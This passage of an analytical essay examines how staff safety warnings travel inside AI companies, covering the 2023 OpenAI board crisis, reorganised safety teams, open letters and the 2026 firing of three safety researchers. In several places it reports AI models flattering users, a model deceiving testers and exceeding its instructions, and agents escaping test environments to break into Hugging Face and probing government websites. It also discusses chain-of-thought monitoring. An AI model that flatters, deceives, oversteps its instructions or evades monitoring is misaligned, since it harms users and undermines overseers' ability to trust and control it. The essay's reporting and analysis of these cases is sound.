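The merger talks with Anthropic show another use of informal ties. Sutskever did not know whether Toner had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her. He recalled that he was very unhappy about the idea of a merger, that the other directors were much more open to it, and that practical obstacles soon ended the talks. OpenAI's lawyer asked him about the links between Toner, Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky and the Amodeis, apparently to suggest a conflict of interest. Those links may explain how the parties arranged a call within a day or two, but they are not evidence that Toner dismissed Altman to help Anthropic.

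Other AI developers also depend on researchers whom competitors would hire immediately, so their boards could face a similar threat of resignations. The outcome might be very different at a company whose staff were less valuable, or if the board could explain its decision. The OpenAI dispute was also about a chief executive, and few employees would threaten to resign because a board had delayed a model by a month.

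### Whether it was a safety decision

The directors' dismissal of Altman was not in itself a safety decision, because they were not trying to stop a particular model. Toner wrote soon afterwards that "we were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work", as Fortune (2023) reported, and Murati testified that her concerns were "completely management related".

The leadership struggle affected who would make safety decisions and what the board would know about them. Toner testified that Altman had not given the board complete information about safety risks. She learned about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter, according to trial coverage by The Verge's Lopatto, and found out that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without the Deployment Safety Board's approval. McCauley said the board couldn't trust what Altman told it at a time when the stakes for safety were about to get much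 higher. During the crisis, Murati texted Altman that the directors didn't want his "hand on agi" (artificial general intelligence, a system with the full range of human abilities).

The directors' most specific safety example is in dispute. Toner testified that OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023 without the Deployment Safety Board's review and that Altman had told the directors it didn't need one. Murati testified that she had made sure the model in her example, which involved a disagreement with Kwon, was reviewed. Sutskever's memo places that disagreement in its section on GPT-4 Turbo, but he admitted that he didn't know whether the review had happened. Toner and Murati may have been thinking of different versions or stages of the release. OpenAI's records could presumably settle the question.

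Altman called his removal an "incredible betrayal" and said the board had given him little justification, according to Quartz (2026). He acknowledged "misunderstandings" but told the court he "was not trying to deceive the board", as ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reports.

After Altman's return, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, serving as a committee of new directors, hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate his dismissal. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. The firm had concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust and not from concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development. It found that the old board had been entitled to dismiss Altman but that his conduct hadn't required it, and that the directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry or giving him a chance to respond. Altman then rejoined the board.

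Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt Taylor's and Summers's independence. But they had joined the board under the agreement that brought Altman back, and outsiders can't tell from a summary how the lawyers weighed the evidence. Toner agrees with the review that the old board wasn't trying to slow the company down. They differ on whether a board that can't trust its chief executive's account of safety has a safety problem. Toner has the stronger argument, because directors cannot act on a risk they don't hear about. The review's criticism of the process is also convincing, and Sutskever himself called the process "rushed".

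Campbell told the court that the new directors did not seem to have "the same kind of safety experience" as the ones they replaced. She had signed the letter to keep OpenAI from falling apart, but the letter had also helped remove Toner and McCauley.

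## Reported warnings by AI company staff and what became of them

When staff warnings at AI companies become public, it is usually because someone leaked an email or resigned publicly. Occasionally the company itself explains what happened, and few disputes end in sworn testimony. The table lists nine cases in which staff at Google, OpenAI or Anthropic raised a safety concern.

| Who warned | Concern | Route | Who decided | Outcome | Company's reply | Evidence |
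|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timnit Gebru, co-leader of an AI ethics team at Google, 2020 | Large language models could spread prejudice and mislead readers | Research paper, then emails | Senior research managers | Gebru left, and the paper came out in 2021 | The paper ignored relevant research, and Gebru resigned | Emails from both sides, who disagree about what happened |
| About 200 Google DeepMind employees, 2024 | Military use of the company's AI | Letter to management | Google's leaders | Staff reported no meaningful response | Google follows its own AI principles | A letter that a magazine saw, and anonymous employees |
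| Jan Leike, co-head of a safety team at OpenAI, 2024 | Products took priority over safety | Arguments with leaders, then public posts | OpenAI's leaders | Leike resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team | Altman agreed that there was more to do | Leike's own posts |
| Expert testers at OpenAI, 2025 | A ChatGPT update "felt" slightly off | Normal testing before release | Unnamed people at OpenAI | OpenAI released the update and withdrew it within days | Releasing it was a mistake | The company's own review |
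| OpenAI staff who discussed a ChatGPT user, 2025 | The user might become violent | Internal debate | OpenAI's leaders | OpenAI banned the user but didn't tell the police, and the user later carried out a mass shooting | It had seen no credible and imminent threat | A newspaper report, partly confirmed by OpenAI |
| Ryan Beiermeister, a vice president at OpenAI, dismissed in 2026 | Sexual content in ChatGPT could reach or involve children | Internal objections | OpenAI's leaders | OpenAI dismissed Beiermeister | The dismissal had nothing to do with the concerns | Anonymous sources, and statements from both sides |
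| Two OpenAI employees, reported in 2026 | Poor monitoring of models during tests | Emails to top executives | The executives | The tests went ahead without extra safeguards | OpenAI takes every concern seriously | Emails that a newspaper saw, and anonymous employees |
| Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, 2026 | AI companies are racing towards systems they can't control | Public posts on resigning | No single person | Chief executives called for a slowdown, but development continued | Anthropic's chief executive mostly agreed | Coxon's own posts and an interview |
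| OpenAI researchers, 2026 | A new model deceived people and exceeded its instructions | Internal testing | OpenAI | OpenAI held the model back | It "didn't quite meet the bar" | A company statement and a newspaper report |

In all nine cases, someone with authority heard the concern. A table like this can't include concerns that nobody raised, so it doesn't show how often staff at AI companies stay silent. The cases are more useful for studying what happens after people speak.

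### Testers who felt that something was off

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of the model flattering them and praising foolish plans, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28.

OpenAI published a review the following week. Before the release, some of the expert testers who try out new models by talking to them thought this one "felt" slightly off. They worried about its tone and style but hadn't identified flattery as the problem. OpenAI's standard tests didn't measure flattery, and their results looked good. Users in a small trial also seemed to like the new version, so the company released it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

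The testers had raised their concerns through the normal route, but their impressions looked weak next to the numbers. Detert and Edmondson found that many employees believe they need solid data before they speak up, and the decision-makers here seem to have applied the same rule. The trial was also a poor check on this fault because people tend to like flattery, so the company was measuring the wrong thing, as with the temperature limit on Challenger's fuel.

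OpenAI promised to let testers' doubts block future releases even when the metrics look good. This should help people like Ruth, who can't yet prove that her hacking score is wrong. But someone has to decide which doubts justify a delay, and that person will probably give more weight to testers they know and trust. A rule that relies on judgement can therefore make informal ties more important.

OpenAI's account is fairly credible because it shows the company overruling people who turned out to be right. But users had already made the fault obvious, so OpenAI had little to gain by defending the decision.

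### The emails about monitoring

Two other OpenAI employees emailed top executives a more specific warning that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to a New York Times investigation carried in Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other organisations.

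The headline is slightly misleading, because the executives did reply. They told the employees that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said the company added no safeguards. The reported reply was only about the schedule. If an executive had examined the concern and rejected it, they might have explained why the existing monitoring was good enough.

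OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that the company takes every concern seriously and has internal channels for reporting concerns, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the investigation. Employees also told the newspaper that Greg Brockman, the president, and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, make many of the daily security decisions, and that Altman wasn't deeply involved.

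If they are right, the best person to warn depends on the kind of decision. A tester with a friend close to Altman is well placed to question a launch, but that friend may be of little help in changing how the company secures a test next week.

This warning matched the later failure more closely than Ed Pierson's warning about Boeing's factory did. The employees had complained about monitoring, and The Next Web reported that the models' breakout went on for months before anyone caught it. Better monitoring might at least have ended it sooner. But outsiders don't know how many other warnings the executives received in the same period, or how many of those were wrong.

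Five people told Reuters that OpenAI employees began warning about security before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 (*OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, 2026). Employees told senior leaders and the board that controls were lax enough for foreign governments to obtain sensitive information about the company's technology. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security, which may have made further warnings seem futile. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI had begun to change its approach to security.

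### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns that researchers raised during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal. The company had planned to release the model in October in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex.

OpenAI confirmed the decision on September 28. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks but that the company had to balance this against unauthorized behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Ray also reports that the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception, and that it went beyond its instructions without checking back (2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t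 Quite Meet the Bar'*). Beaumont calls the decision a delay, while Ray writes that OpenAI would not release the model.

These researchers had several advantages over the two employees who wrote the emails. They could point to the model's behavior in tests, whereas the earlier warning was about what the company might be missing. The head of safety supported them in public. OpenAI had also paused the training of its most advanced models a few days before, after its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) acted unexpectedly on government websites. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, counts this as the company's second halt in three months. OpenAI's announcement that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra came the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump.

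The delay may also have cost OpenAI less than it seemed to, because the company had little immediate need for another model. It had launched GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier and was so short of computing power that it had temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

The decision shows that staff at a frontier AI developer can stop a planned release shortly before its date. But there are too many possible reasons for it to show how much the researchers' relationships mattered. A useful comparison would be a similar concern about a model equally close to release whose faults had attracted no attention outside the company.

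### A resignation and a chief executive who agreed

Jacob Coxon took his concern straight to the public on September 8, 2026, when he announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that could improve itself and surpass humans. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026).

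Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon gave up his shares in Anthropic to leave. Some sceptics suspect that AI researchers talk about extinction to promote their companies. Giving up the shares makes Coxon's warning harder to dismiss on those grounds, but it doesn't make the warning more accurate.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a personal blog post, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". Amodei also called for the industry to slow down. Within days, Altman told OpenAI's staff that he might try to arrange a voluntary pause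 with rival companies.

This order of events resembles Granovetter's threshold model, but these people had other reasons to speak. OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed over the summer that their models had broken into real computer systems. Hubinger and Amodei may also have held the same views for years, so Coxon may have affected when they spoke but not what they believed.

The warnings changed the discussion more than they changed safety decisions. NV's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*, which summarises an Axios article from November 2026, reports that both companies kept developing more powerful models but restricted access to some of them. Amodei could agree with Coxon and still continue development because the complaint was about a race. A chief executive who fears that rivals will continue has a reason not to stop alone. A concern about one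 model is easier to act on because one company can hold that model back.

Axios's article, based on more than 20 interviews, described a split between ordinary researchers and executives over how fast AI development should go. Hubinger, a senior researcher, and Amodei, a chief executive, don't fit this split neatly, as both have said publicly that they are worried. The interviews show that some staff are alarmed but not how many, because the interviewees weren't a random sample of the companies' employees.

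Coxon's departure also complicates Hirschman's view that leaving removes a critic. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that he was due to testify on October 5 at the request of the city council's speaker, Julie Menin, who had urged AI whistleblowers to come forward. He had gained an audience that few employees have, but he could no longer see a new model's test results or speak privately with a colleague before a launch.

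Warnings signed by many employees don't always get a meaningful response. In May 2024, about 200 people at Google DeepMind, roughly 5% of its staff, signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts. Three months later, some of them told Time magazine that they had received no meaningful answer. OpenAI employees had far more leverage when they demanded Altman's return in 2023, because nearly all of them threatened to leave.

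### When both sides dispute the reason for leaving

Timnit Gebru left Google in December 2020 after co-writing a paper on the dangers of large language models. A manager had told her to withdraw it or remove the Google authors' names. Gebru replied with conditions and offered to agree on a leaving date if Google would not meet them. Google refused and said it accepted her resignation immediately, but Gebru says that Google fired her.

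One of the conditions was that Google reveal whom the managers had consulted about the paper and exactly what those people had said. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, said the paper had ignored relevant research. Anonymous review is normal in science and lets reviewers criticise a colleague freely, but an author who doesn't know who objected can't tell whether the criticism came from an expert or from someone whose product the paper might make look bad. The person most affected by the decision had no way to challenge the informal advice that influenced it.

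The reason for Ryan Beiermeister's dismissal from OpenAI is unclear. Beiermeister led product policy and had worried that the company couldn't reliably block child-exploitation content or keep minors away from a planned "adult mode" in ChatGPT. OpenAI dismissed her in January 2026 for alleged sexual discrimination against a male colleague, according to Wall Street Journal sources cited in Newser's *OpenAI Fires VP Who Wasn't on Board With 'Adult Mode'* (2026). She called the allegation "absolutely false", and OpenAI said her departure was "not related to any issue she raised".

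The timing alone can't show whether Beiermeister's objections to adult mode affected how OpenAI treated her. Some staff and members of an outside advisory council also objected, so comparing how OpenAI treated them would help. It would also help to know whether the discrimination complaint came before or after her objections, and whether the people who investigated it had a stake in the product.

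Even if the dismissal was justified, a colleague who knows only that Beiermeister objected and then lost her job may decide to keep quiet. The company often can't correct this impression, because explaining the real reason would mean publishing confidential complaints.

### How moving a safety team changes who can reach whom

Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI after a dispute about money and priorities as well as safety. In 2023 the company had promised 20% of its computing power to Superalignment, the team Leike led with Ilya Sutskever to study how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. Fortune later reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and that the team never got close to the promised share.

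These refusals were safety decisions too, because they determined which risks the team could study. Leike and Sutskever left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

OpenAI has since moved or broken up its safety teams several times, as The Information, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* and The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* describe.

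| Date | Change at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | Superalignment ends after both of its leaders resign |
| July 2024 | Aleksander Mądry, who set up the Preparedness team to test for catastrophic risks, moves to research on reasoning |
| October 2024 | AGI Readiness ends when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigns |
| February 2026 | The company breaks up Mission Alignment and moves its seven employees to other teams |
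| July 2026 | Safety teams start reporting to Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety, and the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, leaves |
| End of July 2026 | The company divides the Preparedness team's work among senior staff in other teams, but denies that it has disbanded the team |

Members of a team share a manager and regular meetings, and some usually become friends. A reorganisation changes the manager and the meetings immediately. Its effect on the friendships depends on whether people leave the company or move within it.

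When people leave, the number of possible ties among staff falls faster than the number of staff. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, said that about 30 people had worked on the safety of highly capable future AI and that only about 16 remained by August 2024, according to *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024). Thirty people can form 435 pairs but 16 can form only 120, so if everyone had known everyone else, losing nearly half the staff would have removed almost three-quarters of the ties. The real network was surely less complete, and the figures were estimates from someone who had left in frustration. Kokotajlo also said that people gave up individually rather than as a group, so each departure may have made the next one a little easier.

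Moving people to other teams can have a better effect. If the seven members of Mission Alignment joined seven different teams and stayed in touch, they would become brokers between those teams. Kokotajlo said that some of the Superalignment staff who stayed could work on similar projects in their new teams. But brokers have less time for one another once they have new managers and deadlines, and each may be the only person in a meeting who has a particular worry, which Asch's experiments suggest is a difficult position.

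When leaders change jobs, their personal ties go with them. The Information described Mądry as a onetime ally of Altman. OpenAI called his new job a "bigger role", although a person who saw the announcement thought it seemed less prominent. If Mądry could speak frankly to the chief executive, his old team lost that access when he moved, and no organisation chart would have shown the loss. His successor would have had to build the same trust. Dylan Scandinaro took over Preparedness in February 2026 after leaving Anthropic, and OpenAI reassigned him about five months later.

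The July 2026 merger put safety staff closer to the people who train models. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told employees that it would give safety "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. This fits the interviews with technology ethics staff, who had more influence when teams consulted them early. Critics say that safety teams which report to a research leader have less independence and find it harder to block a product. Two months later, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which is some evidence against this criticism, though the company was under unusual outside pressure at the time.

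The disagreement over OpenAI's Preparedness team is largely about what counts as a team. According to The Next Web, the Financial Times hasn't withdrawn its report that OpenAI disbanded the original team, and OpenAI doesn't dispute that senior staff in existing teams now handle biological and cyber risks.

Ruth's case shows why the division matters more than the name. She has found that the test software cut off the model's hacking attempts too early, and the same fault could affect the biology tests. In a single team, she might mention the fault at lunch to the colleague who runs the biology tests. If she works alongside the cybersecurity engineers, she can probably get her own test fixed sooner, but her warning about the biology tests may have to go through Jain, who manages the leaders for both risks. However, a central team can become a place where other teams send warnings and then forget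 them.

A network survey before and after the change could show which effect is larger by measuring how often the cyber and biology testers discuss faults with one another and how often they talk to the engineers. If the testers' contact with one another hardly fell, OpenAI would have a good case that the team survived in practice.

### Whose stories become public

Public cases can make a company seem less responsive than it is, because an employee who persuades a manager to rerun a test has little reason to call a journalist. Suppose a company acts on 70 of every 100 serious concerns and rejects the other 30. If one in five rejected concerns becomes public, but only one in 50 of those it acts on, outsiders will hear of about six rejections and one or two successes. About four in five public cases will be rejections, even though the company acts on most concerns. The problem could also be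 much worse than public cases suggest, because employees who fear losing their jobs or shares may never describe the most serious rejections.

Companies have an incentive to publicize the warnings they acted on. They can announce that they delayed a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, without mentioning the warnings they rejected the same month. Even Korbak, Wang and Balesni, whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that until then they could raise safety concerns openly. The two employees who emailed the executives evidently had a worse experience, so no single account can represent the whole company.

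People who argue for moving faster and lose also leave and tell their stories. Around 2020, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer wanted Google to release a chatbot they had developed. The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives had refused, partly because the chatbot didn't meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Both researchers left in 2021 and founded a chatbot company, Character.AI. In their account, the caution looks like bureaucracy, though a colleague who had argued against the release might have described the same decision as a warning that executives heeded.

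Several accounts may also come from one group of friends. Sutskever's memo about Altman made one witness look like several, and newspaper articles can do the same. Some of the five people who spoke to Reuters may also have spoken to other journalists, or the five may have formed their opinions together. Articles that summarise The New York Times or The Wall Street Journal add no independent evidence about what happened.

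Journalists also have personal ties to AI companies. In the article about OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, Platformer's columnist discloses having a boyfriend who works at Anthropic. Other outlets have also reported the article's main facts, so the relationship is no reason to doubt it. But ties like this can influence which employees feel comfortable talking to which journalist, and therefore which disputes the public hears about.

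Staff whose warnings were overruled were not necessarily right. Several leading researchers, including Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li, considered fears of catastrophic AI overhyped in 2024, according to Goldman. An executive who agreed with them could have listened to Leike's team and still refused it computing power. Kokotajlo argued that people inside OpenAI come to see a view as reasonable when most of their colleagues hold it and their incentives favour it. A close group of worried safety researchers could likewise become surer of a danger because all their friends believe in it.

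In 2025 OpenAI staff debated whether to tell Canadian police about a banned ChatGPT user's violent messages. The company decided that the messages didn't meet its standard for contacting the police, and in February 2026 the user carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. This case is the hardest to judge fairly because the shooting makes the employees who wanted to call the police look obviously right. To judge the decision on what the company knew in 2025, an investigator would have to read the other accounts that staff considered reporting then and find out how many of those users ever hurt anyone.

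## Ties between companies: joint letters, outside evaluators and three dismissals

OpenAI has let outsiders examine its internal records at least once. In July 2026 it disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. To investigate, it brought in METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI. METR is an outside evaluator, an independent organisation that tests a developer's models or reviews its safety practices. METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days in OpenAI's offices, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI звільнила трьох дослідників безпеки ШІ через порушення правил конфіденційності* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a Wall Street Journal article. METR published its findings in late August, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3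 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

METR's visitors had six days, so they needed someone inside OpenAI who knew which records mattered and which engineer could explain them. That person was Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at the company. About a month after the findings came out, OpenAI fired Korbak and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three had worked across organisations for years, as many people in AI safety do.

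### Former colleagues at rival companies

Safety researchers often move between the same few organisations. Jan Leike went from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024. Andrea Vallone, who had led research on how ChatGPT responds to users in mental distress, later made the same move, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI loses safety and economics leads to rivals amid ChatGPT pivot* (2026). Korbak worked at Anthropic before he joined OpenAI. Wang interned at OpenAI in 2019, then led a team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and returned to OpenAI in 2025. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, another outside evaluator.

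These moves leave people with friends at competing companies and let them compare employers. Jacob Coxon had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic when he accused them of racing, so neither company could easily say he was guessing about the other.

A friend at another company can also help an employee check a doubt. Suppose Ruth, the tester who thinks her company's software cut off a model's hacking attempts too early, has a former teammate at a rival developer. She could ask whether the same thing has ever happened there. If it has, she can stop wondering whether she misread her logs. But by asking, she would reveal to a competitor, two days before a launch, that her company has a problem with its hacking tests.

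Joint research gives people at different companies a more acceptable way to exchange information. Before they joined OpenAI, Korbak, Balesni and Wang started a paper on "chain of thought", the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. People or other programs can monitor this text for signs that a model is planning something harmful. Researchers from several organisations contributed, because no company can ensure on its own that models' reasoning stays readable. If a rival gains an advantage from a design whose reasoning nobody can read, a company with readable models may feel forced to copy it.

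These ties mostly connect safety staff with other safety staff. A researcher might know a rival's testers better than she knows her own company's launch planners, but those testers can't delay her company's launch. Shared careers may also make people think alike. A worry that reaches executives at three companies may come from one former colleague, much as most of Sutskever's screenshots came from Murati.

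### Four letters and what they asked for

Staff have also used these ties to speak together in public. The table compares four letters, the first of them from a single company.

| Letter | Request | Organisers | Signatures | Senior signatories | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven petition, April 2018 | Google should leave a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage | Google employees | More than 3,000 at first and about 4,000 later, gathered inside the company | Dozens of senior engineers | Google said it would not renew the contract and promised not to build AI weapons, but dropped the promise in 2025 |
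| "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", June 2024 | AI companies should let staff criticise them and report risks without retaliation | Current and former staff | 13, six of them anonymous | No executives | OpenAI defended its safety record and pointed to its existing hotline |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", February 2026 | Google and OpenAI should refuse to let the Pentagon use their models for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing without human oversight | People who said they had no link to any AI company | Nearly 900 within days. The organisers checked where people worked but let them stay anonymous in public | Mostly ordinary staff, though Altman said he shared the concern | OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said included such limits |
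| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | The US government should support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development | Press coverage concentrated on the signatories | 1,134 at launch and 1,324 by August 2. The website lists names and employers | Anthropic's chief executive and several companies' chief scientists | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |

The Maven petition of 2018 got the most direct result. The petitioners were objecting to one modest contract that was coming up for renewal, some staff resigned over it, and Google could grant the request without anyone else's agreement. The number of signatures doesn't explain the result. Roughly 5% of the 85,000 or so employees at Alphabet, Google's parent company, signed the petition. About the same share of Google DeepMind's staff signed the laboratory's 2024 letter, and some of them said they got no meaningful reply.

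The success was also temporary. Google dropped its promise on weapons in 2025, more than five years after Meredith Whittaker, one of the petition's organisers, left the company. An employee who wanted to defend the promise then would have had to find new allies, because signing the same petition in 2018 was not enough to keep people working together.

Every current OpenAI employee who signed the 2024 letter did so anonymously. The Verge Today quotes the explanation that "some of us reasonably fear various forms of retaliation". Anonymity makes signing safer, but readers can't tell whether an anonymous signatory really works at the company. Organisers can check each person's employment, as they did for "We Will Not Be Divided", but signatories then have to trust them to keep their names secret. People are probably more willing to do this when a friend vouches for the organisers, so even an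 anonymous letter may depend on personal ties.

Former staff could sign the 2024 letter by name because OpenAI could no longer dismiss them, but their knowledge of the company was less recent. Hirschman's choice between leaving and complaining therefore became a division of labour, in which people who had left spoke publicly and people who had stayed added evidence that the problem was current.

### When the chief executive signs

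Executives openly supported "Pacing the Frontier". Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reports that Dario Amodei signed it, as did Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, OpenAI's two most senior research leaders, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it. An employee who signs something the employer has endorsed isn't dissenting in any ordinary sense.

The request was also mild. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) wanted governments to have a way to slow AI development if necessary. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately, so an executive could sign without changing a launch date. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

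OpenAI's support for another letter that summer suggests that an endorsement may commit a company to very little. Microsoft led a statement, dated July 24, in favour of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI later joined Nvidia, Amazon and other companies in signing it, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). Supporting both letters is not strictly a contradiction, but models that anyone can copy are harder to slow down.

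Some signatories wanted more than the letter requested. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, hoped that laboratories would start designing ways to slow down before the government got involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" and wrote that nobody was willing to stop alone. Gao may have seen the letter as the most that a large group would sign. When the website listed 1,171 signatories, 76 of them, about one in fifteen, had added a personal comment, which is much better evidence of what a person believes than a signature is.

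Schulman also signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge". In game theory, a fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose ten researchers at each of two rival companies privately want a slowdown. If each thinks the other company's staff want to go faster, nobody proposes one. A public list of names can correct this mistake in a way that private conversations can't, because everyone can see that everyone else has read it. The organisers of "We Will Not Be Divided" similarly argued that the Pentagon could play Google and OpenAI off against each other only while each company's staff didn't know the other's views.

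A signature is stronger evidence that the signer is worried when signing is risky. Imagine a company with 100 safety staff, 60 of whom are worried about the pace of development. If signing a letter could get people fired, perhaps one in ten of the worried staff sign and nobody else does. That gives six signers, all of them worried. If the chief executive has already signed, perhaps half of the worried staff sign, along with one in five of the others, who want to be agreeable or see no harm in it. That gives 38 signers, of whom 30 are worried and eight are not.

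A worried employee learns of many more possible allies from the second list, but its signers haven't shown that they would take a risk. If Ruth needs someone to help her question a launch, six people who signed the dangerous letter may be more useful than 38 who signed the safe one. For an executive, the safe letter makes support for a slowdown look broad but doesn't show how many signers would object to the company's own plans.

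About six in seven of the people who had signed by August 2 were already on the list on launch day, so most of them must have heard about the letter while it was still circulating or on the day it came out. Only 190 more people signed in the following days. The number should have jumped if many employees had been waiting to see a thousand colleagues sign before they dared to, as in Granovetter's threshold model. Perhaps the hesitant people had already seen enough names in private, or perhaps few people hesitated to sign a letter that their bosses supported.

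The letter did not lead directly to a slowdown. At the end of September, executives from six technology companies signed a voluntary safety agreement with President Trump. By then OpenAI had found more cases of its agents misbehaving, and Coxon had resigned in front of a huge audience, so nobody can tell how much the letter contributed.

### Three people in linking roles

On October 1, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang. The company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). A week later, the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, and each posted a separate explanation online.

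In the letter, Korbak and colleagues describe work that depended on contact with people outside the company or their own teams. The table combines the letter with what each of them wrote online, as reported in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) and Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (2026).

| Person | Linking role | Reason OpenAI gave, by the person's own account | The person's reply |
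|---|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation | The way he communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the policies as they then stood |
| Mikita Balesni | Worked with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He kept his managers informed, removed sensitive details and never shared the company's intellectual property |
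| Jasmine Wang | Co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough | Opening an executive's email | She had received access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and reported the mistake within minutes |

Balesni's role was the most complicated. He was trying to get rival companies to promise not to build models that nobody can monitor. According to the letter, he discussed this with members of OpenAI's board and its top executives, and understood that senior people supported it. But informal support from an executive is hard to prove later and may not cover every document that someone shares.

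Wang's link was partly through the term "pacing", which the letter credits her with coining and which "Pacing the Frontier" then made popular. By the researchers' count, 394 OpenAI employees signed that statement. Her dismissal is a different kind of case, because the reason she describes does not involve outside evaluators. She says the emails arrived in a combined inbox that did not show whose they were.

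All three had also publicly criticised the race to build more powerful AI. On September 10, Balesni posted that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Korbak wrote the next day that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that it allowed him to say so. OpenAI had dismissed him within three weeks. Balesni has called the stated reasons a pretext and believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

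On September 1, The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model used a technique that could make it harder to monitor. Korbak and colleagues were especially keen to deny a rumour that they were the source. They say they don't know who the source was, and that the article damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They had also heard talk of a "shared board-level memo", which they say OpenAI never raised with them.

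As in November 2023, a vague explanation led to rumours. The three researchers even ended their letter with the slogan of Altman's supporters, "OpenAI is nothing without its people."

### OpenAI's account and what happened next

OpenAI denies punishing anyone for raising concerns. In an internal memo that the company shared with journalists, an unnamed research leader praised the three researchers' work and "strongly" agreed with their recommendations, which included giving outside evaluators access and keeping models monitorable. OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. *OpenAI Says Three Fired Safety Researchers Got The Boot* (Welborn, 2026) reports that on October 9 the company publicly said it had found a "significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter".

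If this is right, the researchers' letter leaves out the most serious part of the case, and outsiders who rely on it will judge the company too harshly. OpenAI may also have a good reason for saying so little, because explaining which information someone mishandled might reveal it.

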